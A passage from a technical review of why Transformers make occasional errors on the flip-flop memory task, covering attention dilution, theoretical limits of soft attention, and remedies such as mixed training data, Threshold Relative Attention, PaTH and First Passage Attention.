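| Rotary encoding | 100% | 72.8% | 100% |

All four look identical on the training distribution. Rotary encoding, which most current large language models use, passed the dense test and did badly on the sparse one, while the network without position information did the reverse. For the networks with learned distances, the dense result had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across four runs, so it depended heavily on the seed. *PaTH Attention* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for a much smaller, single-layer Transformer with rotary encoding, which got 40.3% of sparse reads wrong and 0.01% of dense ones. But that network also got 6.9% of reads wrong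 on its training distribution, so it had never fully learned the task. That is a different problem from making occasional errors after apparently perfect learning.

Recurrent networks haven't always been perfect either. Sarrof and colleagues trained a small one-layer Mamba on Liu and colleagues' data, and it reached zero errors on ordinary and sparse strings after about 1,400 steps. But Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained versions of its successor, Mamba-2, with only 16 dimensions on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 100. Both the one-layer and two-layer versions scored 100% at the training lengths, but they got only 96.25% and 99.05% of the longer strings entirely right. This shows that recurrence alone doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy. It doesn't contradict the LSTM's result, because these networks were very small and the test changed the length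 of the strings rather than the share of ignores.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes a harder version of the task as one of its difficulty levels. Several variables are assigned new values, as when a program sets `x = 4` and later `x = 2`, so each variable works like a flip-flop with more than two possible values. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on 8 to 256 assignments, learned this well at those lengths. Those with rotary encoding kept performing well up to roughly ten times the training length, while those without position information got worse as soon as the strings were longer than in training. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, generalized perfectly to as many as 64,000 assignments.

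The same benchmark includes results for commercial models that had no special training for it, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They did well on these reassignments, but on long inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens they failed when a new value depended on an old one, as in `x = x + 5`, or when variables swapped values. Simple overwriting is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for the best models on this test, although Liu and colleagues apply a stricter standard than "did well".

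### Whether perfection is a fair standard

The main reason Liu and colleagues give for counting any accuracy below 100% as a failure is that errors accumulate when a larger computation depends on many small lookups. If each lookup fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ lookups fails is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

If a model gets one lookup in 10,000 wrong, a computation that needs 1,000 lookups will include at least one error about 9.5% of the time. So an error rate that looks negligible in a test of single lookups could be a problem in a long computation, unless later steps catch the mistake.

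A model's errors also can't be explained by the task being unsolvable. Liu and colleagues construct by hand a two-layer Transformer that solves the clean version for any fixed length, so the architecture is capable of it. The LSTM learns a perfect solution through ordinary training on far less data.

One objection is that the standard penalizes models for failing on inputs they had almost no chance to learn from. A network that has never seen a run of 100 ignore instructions can fit its training data perfectly with a method that fails at that distance, and nothing in training would correct it. The objection is reasonable if the score is meant to predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use, but weaker if the score is meant to test whether the model has learned the rule, which is the same at every distance.

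A finite test also cannot prove that a model never makes errors. If a model makes no errors in 353,875 reads, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 118,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The set of ordinary strings has only 26,508 reads, so a perfect score on it rules out only rates above about 1 in 9,000. Some of the Transformers that seemed flawless on their training distribution may have made rare errors there too.

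A strict pass mark also hides large differences between models that fail, so the error rate still matters. That rate depends on the unit of scoring. Liu and colleagues count individual reads, while Opper and colleagues count a string as correct only if every read in it is. Zhou also scores whole strings, so that partial successes don't hide a systematic failure. A dense string has about 115 reads, so a small error rate per read becomes a much larger one per string. The network without position information got only 0.15% of dense strings entirely right. If its errors were independent, it would have answered about 94% of the individual reads correctly.

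## How attention can retrieve the wrong token

When a Transformer gets a flip-flop read wrong, its attention may be spread over too many tokens or concentrated on a wrong one.

### How a head computes its weights

An attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query describes the information to look for, the key describes what the token has to offer, and the value holds what the head will copy from it. To decide how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the head multiplies the query $q_i$ by the key $k_j$ to get a score, and then turns the scores into weights:

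$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

Softmax converts scores to weights using only the differences between scores. A token that scores 5 points more than another gets $e^5$, or about 148, times its weight. No weight is exactly zero, so every token has some influence on the average. Theorists often compare this "soft" attention with an idealised "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the token with the highest score.

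### A two-layer network that solves the task

Liu and colleagues built by hand a two-layer Transformer, with one attention head per layer, that solves the flip-flop task. A 0 or 1 looks the same whether it follows a write or an ignore, so the first layer marks the written bits and the second finds the most recent marked bit.

In the first layer, a token's score rises by one unit with each position, and a `w` gets an extra 1.5 units. A `w` one place back therefore scores half a unit more than the current token, and a `w` two places back scores half a unit less. Each bit attends to the symbol before it if that symbol is a `w`, and otherwise to itself, so the layer can mark the bits that follow a write. It also marks each `w`, which does no harm.

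The second layer gives position $j$ the score $c\,(m_j + j/T)$, where $m_j$ is 1 for a marked position and 0 for any other, $T$ is the length of the string and $c$ is a constant. The table shows the scores at the final read of `w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r`, where $T$ is 10 because the answer will be the tenth symbol:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
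| Symbol | `w` | `0` | `i` | `1` | `w` | `1` | `i` | `0` | `r` |
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score ÷ $c$ | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A mark raises a token's attention score more than any difference in position can, so every marked token scores higher than every unmarked one, and the latest marked token scores highest. That token is the 1 at position 6, which is the correct answer.

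The constant $c$ has to be large, because softmax would otherwise spread the weight across positions. If $c$ is 1, position 6 gets only 20% of the weight, and if $c$ is 50, it gets over 99%. Neighbouring marks differ by $c/T$, so a longer string needs a larger $c$. Liu and colleagues let $c$ grow roughly in proportion to $T \log T$.

The six-layer baseline has far more capacity than this, so it is unclear why training so rarely produces a network that makes no errors on rare strings.

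Liu and colleagues reject the idea that their trained Transformers predict from only the last $n$ symbols, as older "n-gram" language models did. Writes and reads together make up one instruction in 50 on the sparse test set, so a network with a memory much shorter than 50 instructions would mostly be guessing, yet the Transformers answered most sparse reads correctly. They also made errors on dense strings, where the last write is close by.

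### When the weight spreads too thinly

Attention dilution is easiest to see in the most favourable case. Suppose a head's scores all lie between $-s$ and $s$. The right token's weight is largest if it scores $s$ and each of the other $T-1$ tokens scores $-s$, so

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (T-1)\,e^{-s}} = \frac{e^{2s}}{e^{2s} + T - 1}.$$

With $s = 5$, the limit falls as the context grows:

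| Tokens in the context ($T$) | Largest possible weight on one token |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.98 |
| 22,027 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |

A real head will usually do worse, since older writes resemble the latest one and score well above the minimum. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that when scores are bounded, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ as tokens are added. It also describes a network trained on sets of at most 16 items, whose weights became more even as the sets grew.

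A larger gap between the right token's score and the others can compensate. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that this gap has to grow only with the logarithm of the length. By the formula above, a head needs a gap of at least 8.4 to keep 90% of the weight on one token out of 512, and 13.7 for one out of 100,000. But training only on short strings provides little reward for a wider gap than those strings require.

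Liu and colleagues note that a diluted weight need not produce a wrong answer. The network can give ignored tokens a value of zero, so that they take up weight but add nothing to the average. Suppose a written 1 has the value +1 and a written 0 the value −1. If the latest write is a 1 with a weight of 0.18 and the remaining weight falls on ignored tokens, the output is +0.18. This still has the correct sign, and the normalisation step in a Transformer can scale it back up. But if older writes of 0 hold a weight of 0.30, the output is −0.12, and the network answers 0.

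The number of competing writes therefore matters more than the length of the string. Liu and colleagues suggest dilution as a possible cause of errors on dense strings, which have about 115 writes, compared with 26 in a typical training string. Dilution is a much weaker explanation for errors on sparse strings, because these are no longer than the training strings, they contain fewer writes, and the number of ignored pairs rises only from about 205 to about 251.

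Length has a clearer effect in larger models. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model that they had trained further to search documents. The model reads a whole collection as its context and outputs the code of the document that best answers a query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They then measured how much the right document contributed to the output of one attention layer, at about the depth where the model settles on its answer:

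| Documents | Right document's share of the layer's output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The layer's output shrank by only about 36% over the same range, so other documents had largely replaced the right one. Single heads did somewhat better than the model as a whole. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the right document the top score for 33% of queries. That share fell to 8% with 10,000 documents, so the scores had deteriorated as well as the weights.

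Gollapudi and colleagues also tested the diagnosis by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which widened the gaps between them. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to over 16%. The right document's share of the attention weight rose about tenfold, but only to 0.019, so a model can sometimes answer correctly even when the right source has very little weight. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range of collection sizes. Its decline looks similar, but nobody outside Google can inspect its attention weights to see whether dilution is the cause.

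Dilution doesn't account for every failure in long contexts. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a comparable adjustment on two kinds of task:

| Task | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens, scores scaled with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one item | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Follow a variable through several assignments | 17% | 0% | 21% |

The adjustment removed the decline with length on both tasks. But the model got about four fifths of the variable-tracking questions wrong even at the shorter length, so those failures must have another cause.

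### When the weight settles on the wrong token

Hard attention would end dilution by giving all the weight to one token, but that token can still be the wrong one. Liu and colleagues prove this for a network with one layer and one head on a simplified flip-flop task. Each symbol in the task means "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", and the network reports the stored bit after each symbol.

The network receives position $i$ as the number $i/C$, where $C$ is a large constant. This is a *linear* position encoding. The query and the key each have a part that depends on the symbol and a part that depends on the position, so their product has four terms:

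$$s_{ij} = A + B\,\frac{j}{C} + D\,\frac{i}{C} + \kappa\,\frac{ij}{C^2}.$$

The first three coefficients depend on the symbols at the two positions. The last one, $\kappa$, is the product of the two position parts and is the same for every pair of symbols. It matters most in long strings, because $ij$ can grow with the square of the length while the other terms grow at most linearly.

Two strings together show that $\kappa$ has to be exactly zero if the network is to work at every length:

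- A single write is followed by nothing but "do nothing" symbols. At the last position $T$, the write at position 1 has a score that grows at most in proportion to $T$, while the score of the newest symbol contains $\kappa T^2/C^2$. If $\kappa$ is positive, the newest symbol eventually overtakes the write.
- The string has one write at the start and another just before the end. The later write should win, but its score also contains a term close to $\kappa T^2/C^2$. If $\kappa$ is negative, that term eventually pulls its score below that of the first write.

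The two-layer construction passes this test because its queries don't depend on their own position, which makes $\kappa$ zero. A trained network reaches its parameters through many small adjustments, and fitting strings of limited length doesn't require $\kappa$ to be exactly zero.

A small positive value can remain hidden for a long time. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1, $C$ is 500 and the write has a content advantage of 5 points over a "do nothing" symbol. Leaving out the linear terms, the first of the two strings gives:

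| Length | Newest symbol's advantage from position | Write's advantage from content | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 5 | The write |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 5 | The write |
| 3,500 | 4.9 | 5 | The write, narrowly |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 5 | The newest symbol |

Beyond about 3,500 symbols, a hard-attention head would put all its weight on a symbol that contains no information about the bit. Someone who tested it only at 500 symbols would see almost no sign of the problem. The linear terms can change the length at which the failure begins but can't prevent it, because the squared term eventually outgrows them.

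The proof covers one layer and linear position encoding. Most current language models have dozens of layers and use rotary encoding, which doesn't produce this term. The proof also concerns strings that keep getting longer, whereas strings in the sparse and dense test sets are the same length as those in training, so it can't directly explain the errors on them. Opper and colleagues hypothesize more generally that Transformers fail on longer inputs because standard attention puts information about content in conflict with information about position.

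### Why the most recent match is hard to find

All writes match a read equally well in content, and only their order determines which one counts. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when a hard-attention head breaks such ties by choosing either the leftmost (earliest) or the rightmost (latest) of the tied tokens.

Heads that pick the rightmost match can also find the leftmost one in two steps. First, each position checks whether there is a match anywhere before it. The head then picks the only match with no earlier match, which is the leftmost. Heads that pick the leftmost match can't find the latest write, or even read the symbol immediately before the current one, because their pick stays the same when later matches appear.

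Real Transformers use soft attention, and computers store their numbers with a fixed number of digits. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, show that such a network, without position encoding, can answer exactly the questions built from "has this happened at some earlier point?" It can handle only tasks for which a finite-state machine never returns to a state it has left. The flip-flop task is not one of these, because its machine returns to an earlier state whenever the input writes 0, then 1, then 0 again. Jerad and colleagues show that leftmost hard attention has the same limits. They suggest that Transformers struggle with the flip-flop task because soft attention can't locate the rightmost write.

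Li and Cotterell also trained five-layer Transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best of 15 runs scored 100% at telling whether a string begins with `b`. The best score at telling whether it *ends* with `b` was 64.8%, not far above the 50% from guessing. An LSTM scored 100% on both tasks. Telling whether a string ends with `b` is essentially a flip-flop task in which every symbol is a write. Rounding didn't directly cause the failures, because the strings were short enough for the network's 32-bit numbers to handle. Training may therefore have missed solutions that this precision allowed.

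This fits Opper and colleagues' finding that a Transformer without position information failed on almost every dense string. The same Transformer made no errors on ordinary strings, though, so an approximation can be good enough when there are few writes.

The impossibility result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' two-layer construction because the two make different assumptions. Liu and colleagues fix the length, give the network position information and use larger weights for longer strings, so each length has its own network. Li and Cotterell ask what one network with unchanging parameters and limited precision can do at every length. Position encodings extend what such a network can do, but it has only finitely many numbers available, so it can't give every position a different number in texts of unlimited length.

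*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) shows what is needed to connect the two results, starting from a lemma that Michael Hahn published in 2020. If a soft-attention Transformer has fixed parameters, position encodings of limited size and no component that magnifies tiny differences, then changing one symbol in a string of length $n$ changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the flip-flop task, changing the last written bit has to reverse the answer. The network's output might still favor the correct bit, but the margin would shrink as the string grew, and a later layer that needs a clear 0 or 1 couldn't use the result.

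Yang and colleagues get around this by allowing some of the numbers to grow. If $s_j$ measures how well token $j$ matches, they replace it with

$$2\gamma n\left(s_j + \frac{j}{2n}\right),$$

which adds a small bonus for later positions and then scales everything up with the length. Two equally good matches in neighbouring positions now differ by $\gamma$. The result differs from that of rightmost hard attention by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, which is under 3% when $\gamma$ is 5. This is close to what the second layer of the two-layer construction does, except that the parameters can stay the same at every length. The growth comes from a scaling factor or from the position encodings, and fixed precision ultimately limits both.

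*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) proves that adding heads that attend only to nearby tokens lets a fixed-precision network check what occurred within the last few positions, which it can't do with global soft attention alone. These heads should help the network retrieve a recent write, but a long run of ignored symbols can still put the write outside their range.

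These theorems rule out a perfect solution for strings of unlimited length under their assumptions. They don't predict which reads a network will get wrong at 512 symbols, and Jerad and colleagues make no claims about training.

### What trained networks actually do

Liu and colleagues examined the attention weights of networks trained on the simplified flip-flop task. They trained some of these networks with a penalty that discouraged spread-out attention. With the penalty, some one-layer networks put nearly all their weight on the latest write, as the ideal solution requires. In a six-layer network trained this way, one head in the first layer did the same. Networks trained without the penalty often answered correctly with much messier attention patterns.

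Liu and colleagues saw attention drift as the string grew longer in a one-layer network with linear position encoding, trained on strings of 500 symbols, about half of them writes. They gave it a string of 834 symbols with a write at the start, another 33 places later, and then 800 symbols that did nothing. At first the network attended to the second write, as it should. The weight then gradually moved away, until almost all of it was on recent symbols with no information about the bit. A positive $\kappa$ would produce this pattern, and Liu and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause.

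The penalty sometimes led to a different error, in which a network attended sharply to an early write that a later one had replaced. In the budget memo example, this would be like confidently looking up the wrong day and answering "Wednesday". Liu and colleagues saw this error with several versions of the penalty, and much more often when half of the training symbols did nothing than when 90% did. They don't have a full explanation. One possibility is that early tokens are visible from nearly every later position, so training has more opportunities to strengthen attention to them. An early write also holds the correct bit by chance at least half the time, so relying on it often works.

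In several cases, the model answered correctly even though the highest attention weight fell on a token that was not a write of the correct bit. This can happen because a token's contribution depends on the size of its value as well as its weight. For example, an ignored token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of size 0.1 would contribute 0.06, while a write with a weight of 0.3 and a value of size 1 would contribute 0.3. When Liu and colleagues accounted for both weight and value size, the largest contribution came from the correct token.

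### Why attention maps are weak evidence of a cause

Researchers often display attention weights as a map, with brighter squares for larger weights. It is risky to conclude that a bright square on the wrong token explains a wrong answer, because wrong-looking patterns also occur with correct answers. In a network with many layers, the token a later layer attends to may also hold information that earlier layers copied from elsewhere in the text.

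A weight close to zero is more informative, because a token with zero weight contributes nothing to the head's output. This rules out the token as a source of the answer in a network with one layer and one head, but in a larger network, information from the token may arrive through another head.

Even a weight of exactly zero may not be the cause of a failure. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) studied ALiBi, a method of handling position that subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the token's distance. The penalty is steeper in some heads than in others. When it is large enough, the computer rounds the weight to zero, and the token contributes nothing to the head's output. In three pretrained models, BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT, weights in the steepest heads should reach zero between 95 and 124 tokens back, and measurements confirmed that many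 weights had become zero.

In one experiment, the strength of the penalty on distant tokens apparently limited retrieval, and these zeros were only a side effect. Schröder and colleagues trained small language models with 148 million parameters and limited the penalty so that it could no longer push a weight to zero. The models became no better at retrieving a fact from a long text, which makes sense because weights that small would have contributed almost nothing even if the computer had kept them. Retrieval did improve when the researchers made the penalty grow with the logarithm of the distance and reset how steep it was in each head.

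## Which changes remove the flip-flop errors

Each remedy for the flip-flop errors also tests an explanation of them. If diluted attention were the only cause, sharper attention should remove the errors. Liu and colleagues could try many remedies because their 19-million-parameter baseline took only about ten minutes to train. They trained 10,625 Transformers and repeated most changes at least 25 times, because error rates vary widely between runs with the same settings.

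### Adding rare strings to the training data

The most effective change was to train the baseline network on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings. Liu and colleagues found that it then made far fewer errors on all three kinds, and in 6 of 25 runs they found none. Their main text gives the ignore probabilities as 0.9, 0.98 and 0.1, while their appendix gives 0.8, 0.98 and 0.1. The appendix is probably right, because the baseline's training data and the ordinary test set also use 0.8.

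The mixture adds long gaps between writes and reads, which almost never occur in the original data. A string of 512 symbols can have at most 254 ignores between the first write and the final read. The chance of a string with all 254 is $0.8^{254}$, or less than 1 in $10^{24}$, at the baseline's setting and $0.98^{254}$, or about 1 in 170, at the sparse setting. A training run of the usual length has 160,000 strings. If a third of them are sparse, about 300 will have the longest possible gap.

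More data of the original kind helped much less. Liu and colleagues tried training on three and ten times as many new strings, and training for longer on the same strings. Both changes reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones, and the gains were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the mixture. This makes sense, because even ten times the usual data would almost certainly contain no read that follows 100 ignores in a row.

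Network size had no consistent effect. The paper's main text lists size among the changes that help, but the more detailed results in the appendix show no steady relationship between the error rate and the number of layers, number of attention heads or network width.

The mixture's success shows that the baseline's errors came largely from gaps in its training data. It doesn't show that the network can extrapolate, because the mixture includes sparse and dense strings like those in the tests. Missing data can't explain every error, since 19 of the 25 runs still made mistakes on kinds of string they had trained on. Longer training on the mixture reduced the number of unusually error-prone runs.

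### Sharper attention and other training methods

Liu and colleagues also changed how the network learned from the original data. One of the largest improvements came from embedding dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers representing each token to zero during training. Setting half of them to zero cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. They don't explain why, but dropout may force the network to spread information about each token over more numbers, which could make its lookups less sensitive to small disturbances.

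The penalty on spread-out attention tests dilution more directly. It reduced errors by about a factor of ten, but some remained, partly because a sharpened head can put most of its attention on an outdated write. Liu and colleagues also tried multiplying all attention scores by a constant, which changes how sharply softmax separates them. Errors remained, and the results were mostly worse. Dilution may therefore contribute to the errors but is unlikely to be their only cause.

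Position encodings that stay fixed during training helped most on dense strings and had no clear benefit on sparse ones. This fits the later results of Opper and colleagues for rotary encoding, which is also fixed.

Liu and colleagues found it very hard to reliably beat the baseline on both kinds of string at once. They got their best results without rare training strings by tuning dropout, position encoding and the sharpening penalty together, but even those networks made some errors. If a single fault caused all the errors, correcting it should have helped on both test sets.

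The experiments did not include another obvious remedy, having the model write down the stored bit as it reads. If a reminder of the current value follows every instruction, the model only has to look back a few symbols. Earlier work had shown that this helps on long synthetic sequences. But it makes the model work like a recurrent network, and it only helps when the lookup is a step the model can write out. A lookup inside the calculation of a single token, such as a carry in addition, could still fail.

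### Counting distance only between relevant tokens

Many position encodings treat a token's distance and its content separately. In one common method, the network learns a score for each distance and adds it to the content score. An irrelevant token can then gain weight just because it is at a favourable distance, and scores learned from short gaps may not suit long ones. Opper and colleagues designed Threshold Relative Attention (TRA) to remove this conflict. An attention head with TRA works in four steps:

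1. It calculates a content score for every earlier token and removes all tokens that score zero or less.
2. It numbers the remaining tokens backwards from the current position, so that the nearest one is at distance 1 and the next at distance 2, however many removed tokens lie between them.
3. It calculates a decay $\delta$ between 0 and 1 from the current token and adds $n \log \delta$ to the score of the token at distance $n$.
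4. It applies softmax to the remaining scores.

Suppose that an earlier layer has marked the written bits in `w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r`, and that the content score is 3 for a written bit and −2 for an ignored one. With a decay of 0.05, whose logarithm is about −3, the final read gives these weights to the bits:

| Pair | Content score | Distance | Score after decay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `w 0` | 3 | 2 | −3 | 5% |
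| `i 1` | −2 | Removed | | 0 |
| `w 1` | 3 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| `i 0` | −2 | Removed | | 0 |

Adding another thousand ignored pairs would not change these weights. Adding more writes would barely change them, because each older write gets only a twentieth of the weight of the one after it, so the latest write keeps at least 95% of the total. In this idealized case, the same mechanism handles both sparse and dense strings.

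Opper and colleagues compared TRA with several designs that include only part of this mechanism:

- *Differential Transformer* (2024) reduces attention to irrelevant tokens. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a learned multiple of one from the other, much as noise-cancelling headphones subtract background sound. A later analysis, *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025), found that this takes considerably more computation and memory than standard attention with the same number of parameters.
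- *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) calculates a "forget gate" between 0 and 1 for every token. The gates of all the tokens since an item multiply together to reduce its weight.
- *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024), or CoPE, also uses a gate for each token, but the gate determines how much the token counts towards distance. If only `w` symbols count, the latest `w` is always at position 1. Unlike TRA, CoPE leaves irrelevant tokens in the softmax.

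All the networks had four layers and trained on ordinary strings. They got these shares of test strings entirely right, averaged over four random seeds:

| Design | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 72.8% | 100% |
| Differential Transformer | 77.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4% | 100% |
| CoPE | 95.1% | 100% |
| No position information | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| TRA | 100% | 100% |

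The Differential Transformer also used rotary encoding, so the comparison shows what noise reduction adds. Noise reduction improved the sparse score by only five percentage points, less than the standard deviation between the model's seeds. A network with no position information made almost no errors on sparse strings. These results suggest that most of the sparse errors came from how the networks handled distance, and that distraction by irrelevant tokens mattered less.

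A forget gate helps a network pick the latest write, but long gaps remain a problem. A gate of 0.99 at each of 500 ignored symbols would reduce the weight of the write before them to less than 1% of its original value, relative to the newest symbol. The network can avoid this by keeping its gates very close to 1, but it must then use other tokens to tell new writes from old ones. Opper and colleagues saw this conflict in the attention maps of Forgetting Transformers with two layers and one head. TRA was the only design that solved the task at that size.

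These percentages come from a smaller network and score whole strings, so they can't be compared with the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured in 2023. TRA's perfect score means it got every read right, but it comes from only four runs. If half of all TRA runs had errors, four clean runs in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The LSTM's 100 clean runs out of 100 are much stronger evidence.

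Opper and colleagues also tested whether a network could find the first or the last occurrence of a "trigger" symbol in a string and return the symbol next to it. They trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 51 to 500. When the answer was the symbol after the trigger, the networks scored:

| Design | First occurrence | Last occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 99.3% | 38.1% |
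| Forgetting Transformer | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| CoPE | 100% | 89.5% |
| TRA | 95.6% | 99.8% |

The network with rotary encoding could find a trigger in a long string, but usually failed to find the latest of several. This agrees with the theoretical results that soft attention has difficulty picking the rightmost of several equal matches. TRA had the opposite weakness, though much milder, probably because its decay favours recent tokens.

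TRA also did much better than the other designs on two tasks that involve no overwriting. In the *induction* task, a symbol from earlier in the string appears again, and the network has to give the symbol that followed it the first time. In the *copying* task, the network has to reproduce a string made from ten different symbols. After training on inputs of up to 50 symbols, TRA got 99.3% of induction strings and 98.2% of copying strings right at lengths of 200 to 300. No other design got any induction strings right at those lengths, and the next best at copying, the Forgetting Transformer, got 3.5% right.

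Opper and colleagues found no sign that removing tokens made it harder for a network to learn ordinary language. A version with about 100 million parameters predicted Wikipedia text about as well as one with rotary encoding.

### Erasing older writes

Instead of ranking writes by recency, a network could remove an old write from consideration when a new one arrives. *PaTH Attention* describes a position encoding that can do this. Every token $t$ has a matrix that depends on its content,

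$$H_t = I - \beta_t w_t w_t^{\top},$$

where $w_t$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 2. The score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ includes the matrices of all the tokens after $j$:

$$s_{ij} = k_j^{\top} \Big( \prod_{t=j+1}^{i} H_t \Big) q_i.$$

When $\beta_t$ is 1, the matrix removes the part of a key that points along $w_t$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Rotary encoding has a similar formula, but its matrix is the same rotation for every token, so write and ignore tokens have the same effect.

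The paper proves that for any length $n$, some two-layer PaTH network solves the flip-flop task on all strings of up to $n$ symbols, with an error probability below $1/n^{100}$. In the first layer, each bit finds the instruction before it. In the second, all written bits have keys that point in the same direction, and the matrix of each written bit erases that direction. Each new write therefore reduces the keys of earlier writes to zero, while ignored bits leave them unchanged, so only the latest write keeps its key. The latest write has a score of $n$ and every other token has a score of zero, so softmax puts almost all the weight on the latest write. Like the two-layer construction by Liu and colleagues, this one uses larger numbers for longer strings.

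A PaTH network with one layer and two heads made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and got 0.0001% of the sparse ones wrong. A Forgetting Transformer of the same size got 8.3% wrong on ordinary strings and 36.3% on sparse ones, about as many as the network with rotary encoding. Part of PaTH's advantage may come from computing each $w_t$ from the current token and the two before it, which lets even a single layer combine an instruction with its bit. However, PaTH runs slightly slower than rotary encoding and can become unstable at low numerical precision.

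A write in a flip-flop string makes everything before it out of date, but in other kinds of text an event may cancel only the most recent item. Yuxuan Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, gives the example of a user who types "cat", presses backspace and types "r". The backspace should erase only the "t". A forget gate can't do this, because a gate low enough to remove the "t" would also reduce the weight of the "c" and the "a".

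First Passage Attention solves this with a running total. In the example, each letter adds 1 to the total and a backspace subtracts 1. Each letter also has a level, which is the total just after the user typed it:

| Key pressed | Total (and the letter's level) | Lowest later total | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2 | Kept |
| a | 2 | 2 | Kept |
| t | 3 | 2 | Suppressed |
| Backspace | 2 | | |
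| r | 3 | 3 | Kept |

The network learns how much each token should add to or subtract from the total. If the total later falls below a letter's level, the letter's attention score drops in proportion to the deepest fall. If the total can only fall, the method is the same as the Forgetting Transformer.

Yuxuan Liu included the flip-flop task in a set of small tests, and the one-layer network passed on all 15 random seeds. This test was much easier than the 2023 one. The strings had 256 symbols and the ordinary 80% of ignores, there were no sparse or dense test sets, and an error rate of up to 1% counted as a pass. Nearly all the Transformers in the 2023 study would have passed it. The flip-flop task also doesn't require the method's special ability, because a write never has to leave older writes in place. The Forgetting Transformer passed on all 15 seeds as well. It had an 8.3% error rate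 in the PaTH experiments, but the version Liu tested also had rotary encoding, so the networks were different.

The method has also worked on longer text. A language model with 110 million parameters, trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, found a hidden five-digit number in every test text up to 16,384 tokens long. A Forgetting Transformer of the same size succeeded only 20% of the time at the two longest lengths. Each result comes from a single training run.

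### Why neither data nor architecture is the whole cause

The standard Transformer made far fewer errors when its training data included rare strings, while an LSTM and TRA made none when trained on the original data. So neither attention alone nor the data alone explains the errors.

The original data contain almost no very long gaps, so they don't determine what a network will do after one. The network's design affects which solution training is likely to find. An LSTM applies the same update at every ignore instruction, so if it learns to keep a bit through ten of them, it will probably keep it through a hundred. In a Transformer with rotary encoding, the attention scores depend on distance, so good behaviour at short distances is much weaker evidence of good behaviour at long ones.

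Adding rare strings works only if the researcher knows which cases are missing, and this is much harder to know for ordinary text than for a generated language. Changing the architecture doesn't require this knowledge, but the new architecture's built-in biases can make other tasks harder. Sarrof and colleagues tested the recurrent network Mamba on 27 artificial languages. It learned all of those that can be built from flip-flops and stayed accurate on longer strings, while earlier results for Transformers on the same languages were mixed. But on languages that require counting, Mamba handled longer strings less well than Transformers did.

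Yuxuan Liu's tests show an even clearer trade-off. In addition to the flip-flop task, the networks had to track three variables through repeated reassignments and, in a separate task, look up the partners of symbols from a list of 16 pairs. Each number is how many of 15 seeds passed:

| Design | Flip-flop | Reassigned variables | Paired symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0 | 0 | 15 |
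| LSTM | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| First Passage Attention | 15 | 9 | 0 |

The LSTM handled overwriting perfectly but never learned to look up pairs, probably because it had to hold all of them in a fixed-size memory. First Passage Attention also failed on the pairs, because its first layer learned early in training to suppress the link between each symbol and its partner, leaving later layers with nothing to look up. When Yuxuan Liu removed the new mechanism from the first layer only, the network passed on all 15 seeds.

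## Tasks that test lookup, copying and matching attributes to names

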